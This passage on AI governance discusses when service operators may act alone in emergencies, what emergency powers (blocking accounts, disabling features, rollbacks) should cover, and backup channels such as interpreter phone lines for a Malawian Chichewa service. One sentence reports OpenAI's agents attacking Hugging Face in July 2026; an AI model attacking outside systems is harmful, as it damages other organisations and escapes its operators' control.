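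Operators have to act alone when serious harm would occur before they could consult anyone else. For instance, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, stopping them could not have waited for a vote. The OECD.AI essay warns that some decisions only seem urgent to the engineers. A competitor's launch may be urgent for a company without being a public emergency.

Emergency powers should let an operator block an account, switch off a feature or restore an earlier version, but not loosen a limit the public has set. Restrictions can do harm too. If the Malawian service shut down during a flood, people might have no other way to report in Chichewa that they were trapped. Operators and communities therefore need to agree in advance on a backup, such as a telephone line with human interpreters. An operator that uses these powers should tell the standing body at once, and the measure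 should expire after a few days unless the body extends it.
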